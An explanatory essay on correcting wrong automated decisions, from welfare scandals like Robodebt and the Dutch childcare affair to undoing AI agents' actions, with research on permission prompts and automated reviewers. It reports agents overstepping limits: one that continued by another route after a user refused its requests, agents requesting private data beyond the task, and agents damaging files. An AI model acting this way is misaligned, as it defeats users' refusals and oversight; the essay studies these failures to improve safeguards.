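When the agency makes a decision, it should save a copy of the data it used and record which versions of the model and the rule it applied. The live file keeps changing, so without that copy nobody can later tell whether the wage data, the model or the threshold caused an error, or find other files with the same problem. If a supplier runs the software, the contract must require these records. Lawfare recommends that government contracts require contractors to deliver contestability as a core feature.

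The agency should also log each action that follows from the decision and each organisation that receives the result, along with the recipient's reference number. The tenant's log would include the payment system, the debt software and the collection firm. It would not include the landlord's court claim, so the reviewer needs to ask the tenant who else has acted on the decision.

The GDPR requires an organisation that corrects personal data to tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This takes a few minutes if the organisation logged who received the data, but may take weeks if it didn't.

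### Sagas and compensating actions

Database designers dealt with a similar problem in the 1980s. A database can cancel a half-finished job by restoring the old values, but it usually has to lock the data until the job ends. If the job takes hours or days, everyone else has to wait. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, proposed splitting a long job into short steps and giving each step *T* a compensating action *C*. They called such a job a saga. The database guarantees that either all *n* steps finish,

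*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ,

or, if the job fails after step *j*, the compensating actions run in reverse order:

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁.

A compensating action offsets what a step did without necessarily restoring the old state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight. Suppose this raises the number of reservations from 80 to 81, and other customers then raise it to 95. Cancelling that reservation should leave 94. Restoring the old figure of 80 would erase 14 other people's bookings. Similarly, the agency should remove the bakery wages from the tenant's current file and recalculate whatever depended on them. Restoring her March file would erase the rent increase she has reported since then.

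Other people may also have relied on the wrong result. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, from 1990, describes an approach meant to undo a transaction while leaving intact the effects of other transactions that relied on it. Suppose another landlord saw the tenant's credit record and let a cheaper flat to someone else. Nobody should evict the new occupant to correct the agency's mistake, so the agency has to compensate the tenant in some other way.

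In a saga, each step must identify its compensating action by the time it finishes, and the system stores the information that action will need. The agency could similarly prevent its software from sending a debt to a collection firm until the software has recorded how to recall the debt. If a debt cannot be recalled, the agency should check it more carefully before sending it. The database must also keep the programs that carry out the compensating actions. Likewise, an agency that replaces its payment system still needs a way to correct payments the old system made.

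Unlike a database, which can run its compensating actions itself, the agency depends on landlords, courts and credit bureaus to cooperate.

### Undoing one stopped benefit

The added fees and debts in this table are invented, like the rest of the tenant's case.

| What happened | Compensating action | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| The payroll match put another woman's wages on her file | Remove the wages and block the match from adding them again | Erases the error from the current file |
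| The agency skipped twelve payments | Pay her 1,680 euros with interest and restart the weekly payments | Restores the money; only compensates for the weeks without it |
| The agency sent a debt notice for 560 euros, and a collection firm took 100 euros | Cancel the notice, recall the debt and return the 100 euros | Erases the debt |
| Her landlord charged a 60-euro late fee and filed a court claim that cost her 120 euros | Pay her 180 euros and confirm in writing that the agency caused the arrears | Compensates for the costs; the landlord decides whether to withdraw the claim |
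| The collection firm reported the debt to a credit bureau | Have the entry deleted and send a correction to everyone who looked it up | Erases the entry, but not decisions already based on it |
| She lost a cheaper flat | Pay the difference in rent for a fixed period | Compensates in part |
| She spent twelve weeks afraid of losing her home | Apologise and perhaps make a payment | Neither erases nor really compensates for it |

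The agency should block the faulty match first, or the next payroll run may attach the same wages again. A saga likewise stops the step in progress before it compensates for earlier ones. After that, undoing the effects in reverse order usually works well. If the agency sent the back payment before cancelling the debt notice, its software might deduct the 560 euros and pay her only 1,120. The agency should still deal with an effect earlier if it is urgent. If the court hears the landlord's claim on Thursday, the letter to the landlord has to go out before then.

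Interest alone would understate her loss. The twelve payments were six and a half weeks late on average, so interest at 4% a year would come to about 8 euros, while her fees came to 180 euros.

The agency also has to restore her status. If the stop removed her from a waiting list for social housing, she should return to the place she would have reached by now, because rejoining at the end would leave part of the error uncorrected.

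Finally, she needs a letter that lists what the agency has corrected, what is still outstanding and who is responsible for it. The letter should be clear enough to show to a bank or landlord. The agency should keep the case open until the credit bureau confirms the deletion.

### Robodebt

Governments have had to reverse wrong decisions on a much larger scale. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's welfare agency compared people's tax records with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the two didn't match and the person sent no better evidence, software divided the annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and claimed benefits in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. She would seem to have hidden A$13,000 from the agency, which would demand money back.

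She then had to disprove the debt, often with payslips several years old. Some people won at a tribunal, but the government did not appeal those rulings, so the method did not reach a court that could have stopped it for everyone. In November 2019, the government conceded a test case in the Federal Court, which declared the debt unlawful.

Most Robodebt refunds went out in late 2020, and payments calculated much like interest followed in September 2022, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. SBS reports that the settlement did not take account of what a royal commission later uncovered about the scheme.

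The law firm Gordon Legal appealed the settlement in 2024, and the Federal Court approved a new one on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* puts the extra compensation at A$475 million. About 125,000 people registered for it, so the average is roughly A$3,800 each. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expects payments to people who chose an individual assessment to start in mid-2028, so someone wrongly charged in 2016 may wait twelve years for full compensation.

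Only people who registered can receive anything from the settlement. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a registration deadline of 6 March 2026, which the administrators later extended to 15 May for late registrations. Yet the welfare agency sent the notices itself, so it already knew whom to notify.

Compensation can also trigger new decisions. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* notes that such payments can be subject to tax and state recovery schemes, and announces legal changes to exempt them and stop them counting as income. If the housing-benefit agency's software counted the back payment of 1,680 euros as income on top of the tenant's monthly wage of 1,150, she would exceed her limit of 1,600 and might lose her benefit again.

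### Michigan's MiDAS

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let a system called MiDAS decide by itself that people had committed fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked MiDAS's conclusions and that the system had automatically added large fines. The agency also ran MiDAS on six years of old claims, going back to 2007. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, 93% of the findings that no human reviewed were wrong.

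Many people had no realistic chance to object. The agency sent questions to online accounts they no longer used, and could find them guilty if they did not answer. Some first heard of the accusation when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes the lawsuit that followed, in which the plaintiffs accused the agency of seizing people's assets without due process.

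The agency stopped making these automatic findings in 2015, and a federal settlement formalised its new practices in February 2017, according to WKAR's *Michigan settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud cases* (2017). By then the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of its roughly 50,000 fraud findings were false. It reviewed the files itself, so the people wrongly accused did not each have to win an appeal.

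Damages took much longer. Claimants sued in 2015, the state agreed in October 2022 to pay US$20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024, with payments due before April. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that about 3,000 people shared the money and got back more than the agency had falsely claimed from them.

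MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) notes that the agency had first estimated that more than 40,000 people were affected. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the state had never taken money from some of those people. But others were too late under a 2019 Michigan Supreme Court ruling that people had only six months from the seizure of their money to give notice of a claim.

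Michigan later faced another lawsuit for collecting money too early. The State of Michigan's *What you need to know about the UIA overpayment lawsuit settlement* (2024) describes a US$55 million fund for workers the agency had ordered to repay benefits before it dealt with their protests or appeals.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority used a model to score applications for childcare benefit, and officials examined those with high scores. The score depended partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Only some of the cases began with the model, because other parents came under suspicion when officials investigated their childminding agency.

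Officials then caused much of the harm by stopping benefits without assessing the individual case, demanding too many documents, or reducing the benefit over the slightest irregularity. These are among the criteria the government now uses to recognise victims, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the state secretary in charge of redress. A family could lose the whole year's benefit over a small fault. Appealing rarely helped, because the highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019. After a damning parliamentary inquiry in December 2020, the government promised at least 30,000 euros to every parent it recognised as a victim, and it resigned in January 2021.

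By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 of them, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Damages are 25% of the amount a parent lost, plus 500 euros for each half-year the problem lasted. For a loss of 20,000 euros over eight years, that is 13,000 euros. The minimum payment is 30,000 euros, which is often more than the formula gives, and about 60% of recognised parents received exactly that sum, according to figures from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

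About 14,740 of the recognised parents, or a third, had first failed a quick check. They were recognised later, when officials had more time and information and heard the parents' accounts, which supports giving reviewers all three.

The Dutch have also gone furthest in carrying a reversal through other organisations. When a parent applies, public creditors pause collection. If the government recognises the parent, these creditors cancel most debts from before 2021 without a further request. By the end of 2025 they had cancelled 1.06 billion euros, nearly half of it owed to the student finance agency. A separate office had paid off 215.8 million euros in arrears to private creditors. Its emergency procedure helped 242 parents in acute trouble and prevented evictions over debts the scheme covered.

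The scheme leaves out most loans from relatives and friends, because officials cannot easily tell how much of such a loan is overdue. The government also cannot force foreign creditors to pause collection, though Belgium's government has agreed to cooperate.

Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a job or a home. By June 2026 more than 20,000 had applied. The original committee would have needed another ten to twenty years to finish, so the government moved most claims to faster routes that pay fixed amounts for each type of loss. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that one of these routes settles about 300 claims a month but needs to settle at least 675. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by October the government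 expected to miss its target of the end of 2027, and that a year's delay would cost about 200 million euros.

Money cannot repair some of the damage. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes a couple whose two daughters, aged 12 and 13, recently came home from a foster family. The children have claims of their own. A court in The Hague has held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, as three members of parliament noted in written questions (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

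### When to reopen every similar case

Suppose the reviewer finds that the tenant was matched to the payroll register by name alone. The same fault may affect other households whose payments were stopped, and many of them will never object. The agency should look for them if the harm is serious, its records can identify the affected files, and the fault lies in shared data, a model or a rule. It has much less reason to look if one official made a mistake in one unusual case.

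Suppose the agency finds 600 uncontested cases in which benefits were stopped because of a match made without a date of birth. It checks 50 at random and finds 10 wrong, so the error rate across all 600 is probably between about 10% and 34%. If asking an employer for a date of birth costs 40 euros, checking all 600 files costs 24,000 euros. At an error rate of 20%, the agency would find 120 households whose benefits were wrongly stopped. If each had lost 1,680 euros, it would return 201,600 euros. Even if the rate were 10%, the agency would spend only 400 euros for each error it found.

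Those 201,600 euros should not count as a cost of reopening, because the agency owed the money all along. The real burden of reopening is the staff time spent on old cases and the resulting delay to other cases.

A reversal that comes years late can be very expensive. By the end of 2025 the Dutch government had paid just over 1.7 billion euros in compensation, according to official answers reproduced by berthub.eu, besides the debts it cancelled or paid off. It had also paid more than 59 million euros in penalties for late decisions, according to the Ministerie van Financiën. Damages and debts grow while an error stands, so these costs are a stronger reason to reopen cases early than to leave them closed.

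The case for finality is that people need to rely on settled decisions and that old evidence may be inconclusive. The Dutch government has used this argument to protect parents. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation, partly because officials had believed that the tax authority never sent those parents certain letters. At the minimum payment of 30,000 euros each, that would come to at least 600 million euros. The state secretary rejected the report as incorrect and incomplete because mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. Finding out would require repeating every full assessment, which she refused to do because the government had promised not to reassess recognised parents and because reassessment would cause them great anxiety.

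It seems right for an agency to reopen old cases to correct errors that hurt people without also reopening those where errors helped them, including mistaken payments, unless someone committed fraud. If it reopened both, a person who received slightly too much in one year and far too little in another might be afraid to come forward.

Finality is a weaker argument when the harm continues. EenVandaag reports that, for now, the Dutch government will not reassess the files of all the children taken from affected families, although it had promised to. A child still in foster care could remain away from home because of an old mistake if the file stays closed.

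Cost may be a reason to limit how the agency reopens cases, but it is a weaker reason to refuse to reopen them at all. The agency can refund money and cancel debts automatically, since its records show the amounts, and ask people to apply only for losses its records don't show, such as a landlord's late fee. It can also limit how far back it looks, but the same limit should apply to its own claims. If an agency searches six years of files for money people owe it, as Michigan did, it should search the same six years for money it owes them.

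## Let users undo what an AI agent did for them

The housing-benefit agency reversed one decision, which an official had approved and the agency had recorded. Someone who delegates work to an AI agent may have to reverse half a dozen actions that they didn't see happen, in applications run by different companies.

Suppose an adviser at a tenants' union tells her agent, "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday." She means a staff meeting, but the agent picks Thursday evening's advice session for tenants. It changes the calendar entry, books a room for Friday, emails a notice to the twelve tenants who had signed up and cancels the Thursday room. (The example is invented, like its figures.)

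The adviser has nobody to appeal to, because the agent was working for her. She needs to find out what it changed and which changes she can undo. She controls her own calendar, but the rooms belong to a community centre and the notice is already in twelve inboxes.

### Four kinds of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them.

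| Class | What undoing it takes | In the adviser's task |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because the action changed nothing | Looking up free rooms |
| Reversible | An exact inverse | Moving an entry in a calendar that only she can see |
| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result, usually at a price | Cancelling a room that she can book again for a 20-euro fee |
| Irreversible | No action restores or adequately offsets it | Sending one tenant's medical letter to the other eleven |

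Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, use five classes. Their extra one, "hard to recover", covers actions that only another person, an outside process or open-ended effort can put right, such as changes to who has access to an account. They also set three conditions for exact restoration:

- The system saved the complete earlier state, or the application keeps a history of it.
- The user can already restore that state without anyone else's help.
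- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the change.

The adviser's private calendar meets all three conditions. If she shares it with the tenants, it no longer does once one of them has looked at the new date. A log of the old booking is little help if only the community centre can reinstate that booking.

The two schemes classify a mistaken email differently. Zhai and colleagues call it compensable, because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi call it irreversible, because deleting the message doesn't make people forget what they read. The better classification depends on the harm. A correction fixes a wrong date if it arrives before anyone has acted on the error, but it can't make a medical letter private again. Agents should probably treat a message as irreversible if it contains private information or if people are likely to act on it quickly.

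These classes describe how an action can be recovered from, not how severe its effects are. Waghmare and Sufi point out that a compensable action can still do serious harm before anyone compensates for it. An agent therefore also needs to consider the consequence grade.

### A catalogue of 536 tools

Agents act through "tools", functions such as "delete file" or "send message" that an application makes available. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to applications. They classed 333 as "no effect", 31 as "restorable", 18 as "compensable", 39 as "hard to recover" and 115 as "irreversible". By their count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything were irreversible. The catalogue doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

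The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI help. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 of them and gave 75 the same label as the catalogue. The check was not independent, because Sufi approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Sufi's rating was stricter than the catalogue's for 67 tools and more lenient for six. The sample included all 31 tools labelled restorable in the catalogue, but Sufi gave that label to only two tools. Many of the differences came from assumptions about whether outsiders would notice a change and who could reverse it, which can't be determined from a tool's name.

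### Restoring the old version can erase later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether some common ways of undoing an action work. In one test, an agent edited a text file, and someone else then edited a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the other person's work. A method that compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file removed only the agent's edit. When both edits were on the same line, that method stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

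Tests with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their code, had similar results. After an agent saved a version and a colleague saved a later one, an undo command that stepped back one version removed the colleague's version from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, an agent created a table and someone added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its exact state before the agent acted, but also deleted the person's row. A check that only compared the database with its earlier state would have reported success.

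These were small tests on made-up files, and none involved two people writing at once, so they can't show how often undo fails in practice. But as with the cancelled flight reservation, an undo should reverse only the mistaken change. If a colleague has noted on the adviser's calendar entry that one tenant uses a wheelchair, the agent should change the day back and keep the note.

The same action can also be easy to undo in one setting and impossible in another. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text, then reopened them. Text in a plain text box came back in their Chromium and Firefox set-ups but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three.

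### TaskVM

Before the adviser can undo anything, she has to know what changed. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a prototype called TaskVM for agents that operate applications as a person would, by clicking and typing. Most interfaces for such agents show the user a list of steps. TaskVM shows what the user wants to be true, what must stay as it is, and what the applications currently display. Yang and colleagues call these the desired, preserved and observed states. A task counts as complete only if

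observed state satisfies desired state **and** observed state satisfies preserved state.

In Yang and colleagues' example, a user postpones a project briefing. The calendar entry and the team announcement should change, but a flight already settled should not. The adviser's desired state would be a staff meeting on Friday, and her preserved state could include the tenants' session on Thursday. The agent's mistake would violate both. However, she would have to think of protecting the session beforehand, and Yang and colleagues accept that deciding what to protect takes work.

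A separate verifier, rather than the agent, decides whether the task is finished. It checks new screenshots without seeing the agent's reasoning. In the experiments, the verifier ran on the same model as the agent, so the two could make the same mistake. It also sees only the screen, and a "booking cancelled" page doesn't prove that the refund is on its way.

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two ordinary agents on 36 tasks across several applications. TaskVM met every requirement on 21 tasks, compared with 18 for an agent that acted directly and 17 for one that planned first. Its three-task lead over the direct agent could easily be chance. TaskVM also restored the earlier state in four of the six tasks that tested this, while the other agents, which had no restore command, never did. Because of its checking, TaskVM took about five and a half hours on the 36 tasks, compared with two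 and a half for the direct agent.

In a separate study, 37 people, many of them students or researchers, supervised agents through both TaskVM and a chat window. The effect size in the table is the average difference between the two interfaces, divided by how much that difference varied from person to person. Researchers often call 0.5 a medium effect.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat window | Effect size |
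|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.55 |
| Sense of control over recovery (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | 0.51 |
| Satisfaction with support (1–7) | 5.66 | 4.95 | 0.42 |
| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 29.8 | 39.1 | −0.36, not statistically significant |
| Users' own corrections that succeeded | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 0 |

People seem to use an undo button when they can see one. Eleven people used rollback a total of 17 times with TaskVM, while two people used it a total of four times in the chat window.

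But Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs, so the agent took the same steps and made the same errors whichever interface people used. The study can show how the interface changed people's impressions and behaviour, but not whether it gets more mistakes undone. Trust rose by more than a point although the agent was no better. TaskVM users were also still overconfident. When asked about the state of the applications, they were about 70% confident on average, but only 57% got everything right. With the chat window, 45% did, but too few people answered in both conditions to establish a difference.

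### Changing the instructions halfway

Sometimes the agent has made no mistake and the user changes her mind. Zhai and colleagues studied how much of the finished work an agent can keep in that case. They add up two costs:

cost of a change = cost of compensating actions + work thrown away.

Their main conclusion is that "an agent's flexibility is bounded by its reversibility". Better planning doesn't enable an agent to unsend an email, for example. Designers can reduce these drawbacks only by giving the agent tools whose actions can be undone, or by having it leave the irreversible steps until last.

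Zhai and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent can adapt to new instructions with the least work by going back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with them. Suppose the adviser really did want to move the tenants' session, and halfway through the agent's work she changes the start from six o'clock to seven. The agent has booked a Friday room for the whole evening, sent a notice saying six o'clock and cancelled the Thursday room. The booking still fits, so the agent keeps it, goes back to just before the notice and sends a correction.

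The published algorithm also compensates for everything the agent did after that point, so it would rebook the Thursday room, and the new plan would then cancel it again. The proof compares only different points from which to undo all later steps, so undoing just the step that is now wrong can take less work. Even so, in 1,008 test runs with simulated tools, the method matched the quality of a full restart and threw away about one-fifteenth as many steps.

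Few systems can do anything like this. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions. Of these, 269 deal with retrieving stored information and only 27 with any form of rollback. Those 27 cover undoing changes to the agent's own memory, to a half-finished task and to the outside world, and the last kind is the rarest. The adviser may need all three kinds. If her agent has stored "advice sessions are on Fridays", it could repeat the mistake next week even after she has corrected the calendar.

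Before an agent acts, the system in *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed action, and blocks the action if it finds none that is good enough. On simulated customer-service tasks, average scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and type of task, and the stronger models often did worse. A check like this can block an irreversible action that the customer wants. However, the scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the check prevented.

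### Ask first or undo later

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case in *GoEX* for letting agents act and having people check the results, arguing that a result is often easier to judge than a proposed command. If an action can't be undone, the user can limit the damage in advance, for instance by letting the agent read email but not send it.

Most products have instead asked for permission, and people often don't read the requests. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% that they skimmed them and 21% that they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). One interviewee complained about having to click something every ten seconds.

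Users' behaviour looks worse than these answers suggest. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove carelessness. To test whether users catch dangerous requests, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

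Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The testers were working on practice code, so they had little to lose, and people would presumably take more care with their own files. These are weaker reasons to doubt the decline over a session.

Even an attentive user may not learn enough from an approval request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval prompts in current products show a one-line raw command, and that previews of the actual change are mainly limited to file edits. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105 of them. People had switched approval off in 80 reports, and the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files in 31, with some reports in both groups.

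Standing rules don't seem to solve the problem. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of those seven, while people who first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked 40%. The second group had set 114 of its 140 rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then usually said yes. Some of those approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might want $12 insurance she hadn't requested.

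Classifying actions by reversibility doesn't necessarily reduce the number of questions users get. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, with a gate that prompted the user before any action classed as compensable or worse. The gate would have prompted users 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run, compared with 1,895 times under a simple rule of asking before every change. Saving copies of private files first, so that the gate could let more edits through, eliminated only one prompt.

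### When a question is worth asking

The cost test for checking decisions also works here, with *H* as the harm that would remain after an undo. Suppose 3% of the agent's actions are wrong, the adviser catches half of the mistakes she is asked about, and each question costs her 20 cents' worth of time. Asking is worthwhile if the remaining harm is more than about 13 euros. Moving a calendar entry back leaves almost no harm, so the agent shouldn't ask. A wrong notice to twelve people could easily leave more than 13 euros of harm.

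If constant questions tire her so much that she catches only 5% of the mistakes, the threshold rises to about 133 euros. Each unnecessary question therefore makes it less useful to ask her about the actions that need checking.

It helps to ask users to approve the plan as a whole. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections are surely matters of taste, but users seem to read the plans. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) placed a few checkpoints within longer tasks, at points chosen to balance time spent checking against time spent redoing work. Of 48 participants, 81% preferred this to checking only at the end, and tasks took about 14% less time.

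A plan can also reveal mistakes that are hard to see in a single action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. The adviser might well approve "Cancel Room B, Thursday" because it looks routine, but she would be more likely to stop at "Move the tenants' advice session to Friday and email 12 tenants".

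Salerno and colleagues recommend that requests show whether the user can undo the action and how. They also want people to be able to refuse an entire approach. One of their interviewees refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route. If the adviser says no to emailing the tenants, the agent shouldn't post the same notice in their group chat.

### What current products do

Products are moving away from asking users to approve each action. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans have used automated review by default, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps. The reviewer targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking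 the user for approval.

This is a sensible use of reversibility, but it doesn't give users a way to undo what the agent did. In Anthropic's test, the reviewer let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Users may also have little say in what an automated reviewer allows. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) found that this kind of reviewer was often the only alternative to frequent prompts that commercial agents offered.

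### Undoing the adviser's meeting

The agent could have handled the adviser's request in a way that left her more room to change her mind.

| Action | Before the agent acts | If she objects within ten minutes | If she objects the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the plan | It names the session, the twelve tenants and both rooms | – | – |
| Move the calendar entry | It saves the old entry and doesn't ask again | It changes the day back and keeps any notes added since | The same |
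| Book the Friday room | It checks the cancellation terms | It cancels free of charge | It cancels for a 20-euro fee |
| Email the tenants | It shows the text and recipients, then holds the emails for ten minutes | It deletes the unsent emails | It sends a correction and asks who has already changed their plans |
| Cancel the Thursday room | It waits until noon the next day | Nothing to undo | Nothing to undo |

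Holding the emails for ten minutes lets the adviser stop them before they are sent. The Thursday room is the only thing she might be unable to get back, since another group could book it as soon as it became free, so the agent waits before cancelling it. Waiting would cost money if the centre charged for both rooms, but she can cancel free of charge until noon.

In the original version, the agent did everything at once, so the adviser has to work backwards, as in a saga. She should get the Thursday room back before telling the tenants that the session is on Thursday again. If another group has taken the room, she needs to find a different one first and include its address in the correction. She should cancel Friday last.

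By the next morning, however, moving the session back to Thursday may be the wrong remedy. If five tenants have already rearranged their work to come on Friday, the move would disrupt their plans a second time. The adviser should ask them which day they now prefer, or run a short session on both days. She has to make that choice herself rather than leave it to an undo button, because undoing the change is a new decision that affects other people.

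### People the agent's action harms

The tenant whose benefit stopped is one of the twelve. After she got the notice, she gave up a Friday evening shift worth 60 euros before the correction arrived. She didn't choose the agent, can't see its log and has no undo button.

Research on undoing agents' actions mostly treats people like the tenant as a limit on what the user can restore. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the user can't restore things exactly once she has read the notice. TaskVM's benchmark checks whether an agent has overwritten things that belong to someone else, and Yang and colleagues warn that a cancellation message can leave traces in other people's systems. Such checks may make agents more careful, but they give the tenant no way to object.

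For now, much depends on how considerate the user is. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses automated review for all the code he writes but checks each action himself when the work touches other teams. That is a good habit, but not everyone will have it. In Yan's experiment, the agent asked to read private messages it didn't need for the task. Across the three ways of giving permission, participants approved 48 of the 101 requests, although other people presumably wrote many of the messages.

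Suppose an employee's AI agent interprets a tenant's reply, "I can't do Thursday now", as a withdrawal and takes her off the list for free legal help. That is an automated decision, and she should be able to contest it like any other. The effect on her is the same whether the software is one employee's assistant or an official system.

A lost shift needs something simpler. The notice should say that an AI agent sent it on the union's behalf, and give the name and phone number of someone who can deal with problems. Her reply should reach that person and pause any steps the agent hasn't yet taken. The union should keep the agent's log long enough to trace what happened, and use it to send the correction to everyone who received the notice.

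The union should also pay her the 60 euros. The agent's supplier may be to blame, but the tenant has no contract with the supplier and can't tell whether the software or a vague instruction caused the mistake. The union chose the agent and benefits from it, so it is better placed to dispute the blame with the supplier. Making the user pay is harder to defend when the user is a private person whose agent has caused a loss far larger than she can pay. In that case, the supplier seems the better one to compensate the person harmed, because it can insure against such losses and spread the cost over all its customers.

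## Measure whether wrong decisions are found and reversed

The housing-benefit agency can now correct the mistakes people report, but it also needs to know how many wrong decisions go unreported. Organisations often count appeals and publish an overturn rate, the share of contested decisions that reviewers change. Neither figure shows how good the decisions are, because people who appeal are not a random sample of the people affected.

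### What 580 objections leave out

After the official's check, the agency stops benefit for 9,440 households a year, and 240 of those stops (2.5%) are wrong. Of the 580 households that object, 120 had their benefit wrongly stopped. If the reviewers reverse 108 of these wrong stops and no correct ones, the overturn rate is 108 out of 580, or 18.6%.

Of the agency's 9,440 stops, 240 were wrong, or 2.5%. The agency reversed 108 of those 240, or 45%. Another 12 households objected and wrongly lost, and 120 never objected. A newspaper might conclude that nearly one stop in five is wrong, which is about seven times the true rate. The agency might answer that it had to reverse only 1.1% of all stops, which is less than half the true rate.

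Let *W* be the number of wrong stops and *R* the number of right ones. Let *a* be the share of wrongly stopped households that object, *b* the share of rightly stopped ones that do, and *r* the share of valid objections that reviewers recognise. Then

overturn rate = *raW* / (*aW* + *bR*),

share of wrong stops undone = *ra*.

The overturn rate also depends on *b*, so it changes when more people with weak cases object, even if the agency corrects the same errors.

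| Change at the agency | Objections | Reversals | Overturn rate | Wrong stops undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 108 | 18.6% | 45% |
| The first check lets through twice as many wrong stops | 700 | 216 | 30.9% | 45% |
| A longer form deters half of the valid objections and four-fifths of the others | 152 | 54 | 35.5% | 22.5% |
| Chatbots help many more people object | 1,572 | 173 | 11.0% | 72% |
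| Reviewers recognise only half of the valid objections | 580 | 60 | 10.3% | 25% |

With the longer form, the agency has the highest overturn rate but reverses the smallest share of its wrong stops. The last two rows have almost the same overturn rate, but the agency reverses nearly three times as many errors in one as in the other. Rewarding reviewers for a low overturn rate also gives them a reason to refuse valid objections.

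### Recheck stops that nobody contested

To find the missing errors, the agency can investigate a random sample of 400 of the 8,860 uncontested stops. The investigator should phone the employer and the household instead of rechecking the screen the official saw. If the agency only wrote to the 400 households and counted those that replied, it would again be relying on people who chose to come forward.

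Suppose the investigator finds five errors, a rate of 1.25%. Across all 8,860 files, that suggests about 111 wrong stops, close to the true 120. Because five is a small number, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.4% to 2.9% (a 95% confidence interval), or between about 36 and 256 households.

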